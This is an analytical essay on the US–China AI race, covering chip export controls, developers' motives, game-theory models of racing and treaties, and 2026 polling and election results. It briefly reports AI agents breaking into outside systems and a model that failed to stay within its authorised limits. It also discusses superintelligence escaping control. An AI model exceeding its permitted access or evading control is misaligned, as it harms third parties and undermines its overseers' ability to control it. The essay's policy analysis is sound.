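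The policy drew heavy criticism in November 2026. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times investigation that found some approved buyers had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of the Chinese military. The Times also reported that US officials had linked a former executive of Megaspeed to Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, and Commerce agents had spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

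On 16 November Commerce issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to listed foreign organisations. Members of both parties want to go further. One bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

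Companies can easily adapt the race argument to suit what they sell. Nvidia, which sells chips, defines winning as getting the world to use American chips. Anthropic, which trains models, wants to deny Chinese developers the computing power to catch up. In 2025, OpenAI asked for strict controls on China and fewer limits on sales to friendly countries, where it hopes to find customers. Transformer's main funder has close links to Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about treating Anthropic's position as disinterested. But Nvidia and Anthropic make opposite recommendations, and if selling H200s to China is a mistake, Anthropic is right even if it benefits from saying so.

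### Developers who ask to slow down

Several industry leaders asked for a slower race in 2026, which a purely self-interested industry would not be expected to do. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay behind his September appeal, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the developers, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Trump and his allies called the concerns overblown or self-serving, so both sides now accuse developers of hiding self-interest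 behind a public cause.

The suspicion is reasonable here too. A slowdown that binds everyone would tend to preserve the companies' existing order, which suits those at the front. It would also save them money they now spend keeping up with one another.

Changes in what a company asks for are more informative. In March 2025 OpenAI wanted a voluntary federal scheme with liability protection for those who joined. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) was asking Congress for mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models before release, yearly independent audits and enforceable penalties. It also said that no single company should decide the pace of AI. This shift is real but limited. OpenAI still wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The evaluations would give officials much better information but no new authority to block a release.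 Evaluators could only recommend changes, and if they missed their deadline the company could go ahead.

Pausing work is a bigger sacrifice for a company than supporting a proposal, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026 after their own AI agents had broken into outside systems. In August OpenAI put a two-week pause on part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in some riskier training. In September OpenAI shelved the public release of a model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters'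 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions show that the companies sometimes put other concerns ahead of the race. They are weak evidence of altruism, since a developer whose agents attack other people's computers also has to consider lawsuits, customers and regulators. Most of the delays were also short, and a company can expect to keep its place after losing two weeks. Nobody outside the companies knows how long either would have waited if a competitor had been about to overtake it.

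For several years, Anthropic was the developer most closely associated with a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its development work. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

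This is compatible with Amodei's appeal seven months later. A person can refuse to stop alone and sincerely want everyone to stop together, and the result may be worse if a careful company drops out while the others continue. But the change matters to whom the race serves, because the competitor could be OpenAI or Google as easily as a Chinese company. Anthropic's willingness to pause for safety now depends partly on a commercial contest in which the public has no particular stake.

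### What motives can show

None of this shows that the race argument is false. A roofer who says a roof needs replacing will profit from the job, but the roof may still leak. The owner should inspect it, and the roofer's motive matters more if that is hard to do.

Some of the companies' claims are easy to check. Anyone can look up how much generating capacity China added in 2024, so OpenAI's interest in the tax credit hardly matters. Altman's 2017 warning about a secret Chinese project was much harder for outsiders to check, and his interest in the funding was a good reason to discount it until someone had checked it. The same goes for a developer's private estimate of how far ahead it is, or how soon its next model will change the balance of power. Officials hear many such claims, mostly from people with a commercial interest in them.

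Companies can also use a true claim about China to argue for a bad policy. China may be building power stations far faster than the United States, but it doesn't follow that American taxpayers should guarantee loans for data centres, or that states should lose the power to regulate AI. Each request needs its own argument, and companies that invoke the race often aren't asked for one.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing to superintelligence now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. Companies that exaggerate a race in order to win a tax credit or defeat a bill could then help bring about the race they described.

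## The case that a race leaves both nations worse off

A race can harm both countries even if their officials and executives are honest about it. Each side speeds up because the other might, so neither gets further ahead and both spend less time making their systems safe. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when this happens.

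The models differ mainly in how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race, and in whether restraint means that everyone builds AI more carefully or that nobody builds it.

### How competition lowers safety

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities:

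- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- *μ* (the Greek letter mu) measures how much skill matters. If it is large, cutting corners gains a team little. If it is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more skilful one.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
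- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s*, which measures how careful the team was, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

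Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In their simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by *μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*.

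Suppose *μ* is 2. Two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 would take full precautions, and there would be no disaster. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 60%, but it drops to 20% if their enmity falls to 0.5. These percentages illustrate how strongly the danger can depend on the number of teams and their enmity, and aren't forecasts.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. For two teams with *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero when neither team knows any capabilities to 33% when each knows its own, and to 42% when each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

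There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters little. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between competitors and encouraging them to merge. In their model, five American developers count as five competing teams even if China has none, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would remove only part of the pressure to race. The model also assumes that safety work always slows development. If careful developers had fewer accidents and kept more customers, they would have less reason to neglect safety.

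### When racing is worth the risk

The following illustration uses invented numbers to compare two policies for one country. Let *q* be its chance of winning, *d* the chance of catastrophe and *e* its enmity. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − *e*, and a catastrophe 0. The expected value of a policy is

*V* = (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*(1 − *q*)).

The first bracket is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second is the average value of the outcome without a catastrophe. Suppose restraint gives the country a 50% chance of winning and a 5% chance of catastrophe, and racing raises those chances to 80% and 20%.

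| Enmity | Value of restraint | Value of racing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.855 | 0.768 | Restraint |
| About 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.72 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 0.523 | 0.656 | Racing |

Two people can agree on every probability and still rightly prefer different policies. A nurse who expects AI to bring better medicine whoever builds it might have an enmity of 0.2, while an executive who runs an AI developer and badly wants to be first might have an enmity of 0.9. If the government races on the executive's advice, it serves his interests and harms the nurse's.

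A citizen can also have more enmity than an executive. A citizen who expects a rival's victory to end her country's independence may have an enmity of 0.9, while an executive whose company could do business under either power may have one of 0.2. She would be right to prefer racing even though he would be right to prefer restraint. To judge what its public should want, a government therefore has to know what people would lose if the rival won, as well as how dangerous racing is.

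The answer depends heavily on the risk figures, which are invented. If racing had a 40% chance of causing catastrophe, restraint would be better for almost any enmity up to 1. If the chance were 10%, racing would be better for anyone with an enmity above about 0.17.

So far, the illustration assumes that the rival doesn't respond. If both countries race, each is back to a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of catastrophe is still 20%. At an enmity of 0.9, each gets 0.44, compared with 0.523 if both hold back. Mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint at every level of enmity from 0 to 1, because it increases the danger to both countries without improving either one's odds of winning.

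### The Manhattan Trap

The illustration leaves out war and treats a safe win as good for the winning country. Katzke and Futerman (2024) question both simplifications in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that racing is a mistake if two assumptions made by supporters of an American superintelligence project are true.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, AI would have to increase that state's military power so suddenly that rivals could not keep up, and it would have to undermine their ability to deter an attack with the threat of nuclear retaliation. The second assumption is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival.

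Katzke and Futerman think these assumptions imply three dangers.

**Great-power war.** If Chinese leaders thought an American project would soon put them permanently at Washington's mercy, they would have a strong reason to stop it. They might use cyberattacks, bomb data centres and chip factories, or even risk a limited nuclear strike. American leaders would have the same reason to attack a Chinese project.

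Rivals racing to build superintelligence already understand what it means, so a country can't rely on their ignorance to avoid this danger. Secrecy would be hard to keep, because rivals could watch the project's construction sites, electricity use and researchers. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Rivals might hold off if they thought they could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. This challenges Aschenbrenner's hope that a lead could give a country time to make its AI safe.

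Better security would not solve the problem. It would make it harder for rivals to keep up cheaply by stealing the project's research or model weights, but that would give them more reason to attack.

**Loss of control.** Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. But a system that could defeat every army would, if it escaped control, also threaten the state that built it. AI could probably give one state such a large advantage only if it improved extremely quickly, which would leave very little time to develop and test ways of controlling it.

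**Damage to liberal democracy.** Whoever directed the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, warns that traditional limits on executive power would become "merely advisory". A secret crash programme would also give the public little chance to influence the system before it was finished.

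This argument is a strong reply to people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage, but a much weaker one to people who want only a short lead to give defenders a head start. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

The danger of a deliberate attack is also uncertain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two co-authors suggest that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so be unlikely to start a war over it. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think leaders would be more likely to strike if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving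 itself.

War could also start less deliberately. Governments can count missiles and aircraft much more easily than they can measure AI, so two states might enter a crisis each confident that it was stronger. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race could also make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many people who think the race is unavoidable describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both held back than if both raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses nuclear weapons as an example. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, but if it alone has them, it can take 2 from its rival. The first number in each pair is the country's own payoff, and the second is its rival's.

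| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Country refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Country builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Building gets a country 1 rather than 0 if its rival refrains, and −1 rather than −2 if its rival builds, so it builds either way. The rival does the same, and both end up with −1 when they could have had 0 by refraining. Even if they promised each other to refrain, each would have a reason to break the promise.

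Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it were confident that its rival would too. Other writers call this a stag hunt or a type of coordination game.

| Trust dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Country races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival restrains itself, the country prefers 10 to 2 and does the same. If the rival races, the country prefers 1 to 0 and races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the countries' problem is to reach the better one. (The published table has the numbers in the two mixed cells the other way round. Read in the usual order, it would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, which isn't the game the text describes.)

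They chose these payoffs to reflect the dangers. If winning alone probably means war, an uncontrolled system or a coup, no sensible government would prefer it to a world in which nobody races. But the table doesn't prove that governments see winning that way. With the numbers from the earlier illustration, the same race can be either kind of dilemma. The next table assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if either country races, and a 20% chance of winning for a country that holds back while the other races.

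| What the countries do | Country's value at enmity 0.2 | Country's value at enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 0.855 | 0.523 |
| It races alone | 0.768 | 0.656 |
| Both race | 0.720 | 0.440 |
| It restrains itself alone | 0.672 | 0.224 |

The race is a trust dilemma at an enmity of 0.2, because racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, but it becomes a prisoner's dilemma at 0.9. By reducing their hostility, the two governments could stabilize an agreement that neither would otherwise keep.

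Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a more general condition. The three work at RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. In their model, the country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either speeds up development, both pay a shared cost *c* for the extra danger. A country that keeps to the slower pace while its rival speeds up has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than a half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

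(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by speeding up alone. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, that gain is 2.4. Each country then speeds up whatever the other does if the shared harm is 1, but mutual restraint is stable if the shared harm is 5.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which countries find it easier to hold back if careful development brings good returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. That is discouraging if fast developers are earning the most from each new model and expect AGI within a few years. In later work at RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that dangers that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

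### Slowing down or stopping

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, restraint means that neither side builds superintelligence. If the rival has really stopped, a country doesn't need to race to avoid losing. It has to compare the present situation only with the gamble of building superintelligence itself, which might bring victory or doom. On the essay's assumptions, restraint is better if the probability of doom is greater than

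1 / (1 + how many times worse doom is than winning is good).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the probability of doom has to be above 50% for a race to leave both nations worse off. That threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold.

Losing matters in Armstrong's model and in the illustration because restraint there makes the race safer without ending it. Somebody still wins, so a country that fears its rival still has a reason to race. An agreement to stop would therefore reassure a frightened public more than an agreement to be careful, provided people believed the rival would keep it. But stopping also means giving up the benefits of a safe superintelligence, or at least delaying them, and someone who expects it to cure her disease might reasonably object.

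Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a pause in which states maximise safety but one of them still wins eventually. Unlike Armstrong, they allow a catastrophe to be worse than total defeat. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race and are fairly sure what capability it takes to win. By their formulas, a mutual pause is stable if the gap in value between total defeat and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between total defeat and a safe win. At about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if its rival kept racing.

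If one state is well ahead in the model, it may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind races because that is its only real chance of overtaking.

Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more likely because governments and publics increasingly worry about losing control of AI. Some of their evidence is outdated, such as Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in 2025. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

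### Where the numbers come from

None of these researchers has measured how much danger a race adds. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. They base the 15% on surveys, including one in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But the respondents were judging the danger of advanced AI in general. A government deciding whether to race needs to know how much of that danger it could avoid by holding back, which is surely less than all of it.

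The thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 depend on that 15% and on assumptions about how much a winner gains. The 10% threshold in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* depends on the assumption that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* come from the argument for restraint, so they can't be evidence for it.

Some conclusions don't require such precise inputs. In Armstrong's model, greater enmity never makes the race safer, whatever the numbers. And if racing adds any danger without changing either country's odds of winning, it leaves both worse off, unless getting AI sooner has a large benefit. Someone who expects AI to save millions of lives a year might accept some extra risk to have it five years earlier, even if the rival had it at the same time.

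### When leaders and citizens play different games

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that a state wants above all to survive. Real leaders may also want to dominate a rival, win the next election or go down in history. A leader who expects to gain a lot from winning alone is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the country's citizens are in a trust dilemma. People in both countries could then want an agreement that neither government would keep.

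Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each nation as a single rational actor. They give the example of an American ruling party that makes short-term choices to keep the presidency, at the expense of the country's long-term interests. Developers would also still be racing one another, so a government that wants to keep an agreement with its rival must be able to make its own developers obey.

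Leaders share the public's interest in avoiding a nuclear war or an uncontrolled superintelligence, either of which could kill a president as easily as a voter. The danger to democracy is different, because the person who ended up in charge of a superintelligence might be happy with fewer checks and balances. A leader could therefore rationally accept this danger when the public should not.

### Why verification need not be perfect

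Katzke and Futerman argue that a country in a trust dilemma has no reason to cheat on a treaty unless it thinks its rival is cheating, so inspectors need only give each country enough confidence that the other is complying. They are answering supporters of racing, who often say that a treaty would fail because a country could cheat.

With the payoffs in their table, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 50%. In the illustration with an enmity of 0.2, the threshold would be about 36%. With an enmity of 0.9, the country shouldn't hold back even if it were certain that its rival would, because it would prefer to race alone.

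Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which fear alone leads a state to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it is about to build. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would build. But if inspections reduced the chance of China building one to 5%, the same government would hold back.

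Katzke and Futerman also draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may expose military secrets. Later research suggests that agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the technology isn't widely used in the economy or the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

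This is probably the weakest step in their case. Developers improve AI by training better versions of products that customers already use, so a project might look like ordinary commercial work until very late, and stopping it would interrupt a valuable industry. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power. Rendall and his co-authors expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

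Armstrong's findings suggest that two hostile governments could become more reckless if inspectors told them exactly how close their rival was. Inspectors should therefore, if possible, report whether a country is keeping the agreement without revealing how good its systems are.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to prevent a race that doesn't require rival states to trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had led the 2021 national commission on AI, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time. They argue that if one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. States that expected this would have little reason to try. The three call this Mutual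 Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutually assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

Katzke and Futerman count the threat of attack among the costs of racing, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat will stop the race from starting. In the earlier illustration, racing appeals to a hostile country because it raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If expected sabotage brought that chance back to 50%, even a country with an enmity of 0.9 would do better to hold back, because racing would be worth 0.44 and restraint would be worth 0.523.

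Deterrence also addresses a case that Armstrong's model excludes, in which a country would prefer a catastrophe to its rival winning. In a passage quoted by Rendall and his co-authors, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials who thought this way about AI would accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Such officials would care little about promises of mutual safety, but they might still respond to a threat to destroy their country's AI project.

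The main criticism is that the threat of sabotage may not be believable. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a project, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. They cite a 2025 essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Timing is also a problem, because a government trying to stop a superintelligence would have to attack before the system existed. Retaliation for a nuclear attack follows an unmistakable event, but this decision would rest on an estimate of how close the rival was, while the rival insisted that it was only training a better commercial model. A government that acted too early might start a war over a project that would have failed, while one that acted too late might find that the rival had already copied the model weights elsewhere or could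 defend itself. A state that planned to race could also move its data centres underground or scatter them, which would make sabotage harder and give its rivals a reason to strike sooner.

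## What publics gain from the race and what they say they want

Whether a country should race depends partly on how much its citizens would gain from winning and how much danger they would accept to win. Game theory can't supply either number, but company figures and studies of work give some idea of the gains, and polls and elections give some idea of what people want.

### Who has gained so far

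The developers have grown very fast. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gives a similar figure for OpenAI in late September. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the figures are for revenue, not profit. OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

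The gains for other businesses are less clear. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

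Programmers adopted AI early, so software is a good place to look for gains in output. In a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so the public was getting only a little more software that it wanted to use.

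The evidence on jobs is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find that AI was pushing people out of work across the economy. Both can be true if employers are hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff. The gap alone doesn't show how much of it AI caused, since a slump in hiring at technology firms would also affect young programmers most.

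In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. They may be right, but employment figures don't yet show job losses from AI.

Some public gains don't appear in any of these figures, such as a student learning algebra from a free chatbot. Some costs are also hard to see in national totals, such as a higher electricity bill in a town near a new data centre. Trump has tried to limit these costs by making technology companies promise to pay their own way and making data centres pay a dividend to their neighbours, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*.

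So far, developers and their investors have made the largest measurable gains. The public has also gained, but its gains are smaller and harder to measure, and some young workers may have lost out.

### Which gains depend on being first

The profits developers earn, the taxes they pay and a secure supply of the technology depend on a country's own companies staying near the front. Better medicine, cheaper software and good tutoring, which are most of what politicians promise ordinary people, depend much less on who leads.

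The Census figures suggest that slow adoption limits these wider benefits more than slow invention does. At the recent pace, the share of firms using AI rises by about 1.5 percentage points in three months, roughly the length of the American lead over China on Graylin's estimate. Over 18 months, the highest estimate of the lead that Edelman has heard, the share would rise by about nine points, and most firms would still not be using AI. A government that wanted to spread the benefits could do more by helping small businesses and hospitals use existing models than by getting the next model a few months sooner.

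Coming first would matter much more if the leader kept its best systems for itself, or if automated research turned a short lead into a lasting one.

### What Americans say about the pace

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About a quarter thought the pace was about right. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans also said it was too fast. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

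Voters polled earlier that month were less concerned. Half thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want the government to stop it. Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September and asked about a pause in AI development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. Trump's 2024 voters were almost evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% against.

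The answer options probably affected the result. As Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* describes them, one combined the view that AI is already good enough with support for a pause to reduce the risks. The other was to continue development for the sake of large benefits to humanity. Neither mentioned China, lost jobs or how long a pause would last. Neither option fitted someone who thinks AI isn't good enough yet but is too dangerous to keep developing.

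Timing may have mattered too. Public First began its interviews the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, when warnings from AI researchers were all over the news. But American unease is older than that. In 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and 63% of voters thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*

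### What they say about beating China

Opponents of the race often cite the polls above, while supporters can cite CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports its YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted development to slow down. Very few wanted to stop it completely.

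These answers are consistent if people want the United States to stay ahead while developing AI more slowly. That is possible if the American lead is large enough to shrink without disappearing, or if China slows down too. Otherwise people have to choose between the lead and the slower pace, and a poll with separate questions about each can't show which they would give up.

AP-NORC asked respondents how important various aims should be to the government. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many gave that rating to protecting workers. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Respondents could rate every aim as very important, so this doesn't measure a trade-off either, but the gap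 between control and competition is large.

Politico's poll came closer to asking people to choose between keeping up in AI and safety. Nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks, Irtafax reports. But in several of the six countries polled, most people found it acceptable for their own country to fall behind if that meant a safer and more responsible approach, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

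### Europe, Britain and China

The same poll covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. In most of the countries, supporters were the largest group but fell just short of half, although Digi24 describes them as a majority.

Europeans tend to put regulation ahead of speed when pollsters ask them to compare the two. YouGov surveyed seven EU countries after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where European leaders had promised lighter rules and more investment. In each country, between 55% and 73% of respondents thought effective regulation of AI was more important than encouraging its development. In Britain, King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026. Only 28% thought AI was positive for the country, two-thirds backed close regulation of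 AI firms even if it slowed innovation, and 53% wanted companies to pay a tax to retrain workers.

But Europeans also dislike depending on foreign technology. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* describes an EU survey in which 85% wanted digital infrastructure under European control and 82% wanted to rely less on technology from outside the EU. Europe could become less dependent by building its own capable models, but it would have to spend heavily to catch up. People who want both strict rules and independence may have to pay more for systems that aren't quite as good.

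None of these polls included anyone in China, so the claim that both publics want out of the race has evidence only for the American public. It is unknown whether Chinese citizens also want a slower pace, and a survey there would be hard to interpret because people may be reluctant to criticise a national policy.

### The November 2026 elections

In the US midterms of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and now hold 56 in the Senate. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Three-quarters would oppose a new data centre in their community.

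Lau and colleagues say NBC's question covered AI as well as data centres. If so, the 56% includes people worried about either superintelligence or noise from data centres.

The evidence also does not show that AI decided the election. Nazzaro and Frazin note that voters worried more about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A voter can call data centres a major factor and still choose a candidate mostly for other reasons, such as the economy.

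### How many ballot measures, and what they measured

Voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centres, though published counts of the measures differ. More Perfect Union, an advocacy group, counted 47, of which 44 passed (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*). Tom's Hardware cites two trackers with totals of 45 and 46.

The best count comes from Ballotpedia, a non-profit encyclopaedia of American elections, which lists the measures by type. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of the 41 measures on 3 November, approving 27 restrictions and defeating 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Six earlier votes bring the total for the year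 to 47 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*), which may explain some of the confusion. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says voters "passed" more than 40 restrictions, which is true only if voting down a rezoning plan counts as passing a restriction.

Five of the 27 restrictions were full bans. Others applied only to large sites, lasted six months or required a public vote before construction. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

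The voters behind the striking 40-to-1 result weren't a representative sample of the nation. More Perfect Union counted about 266,000 votes, and Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. Many of these places held votes because somebody wanted to build there.

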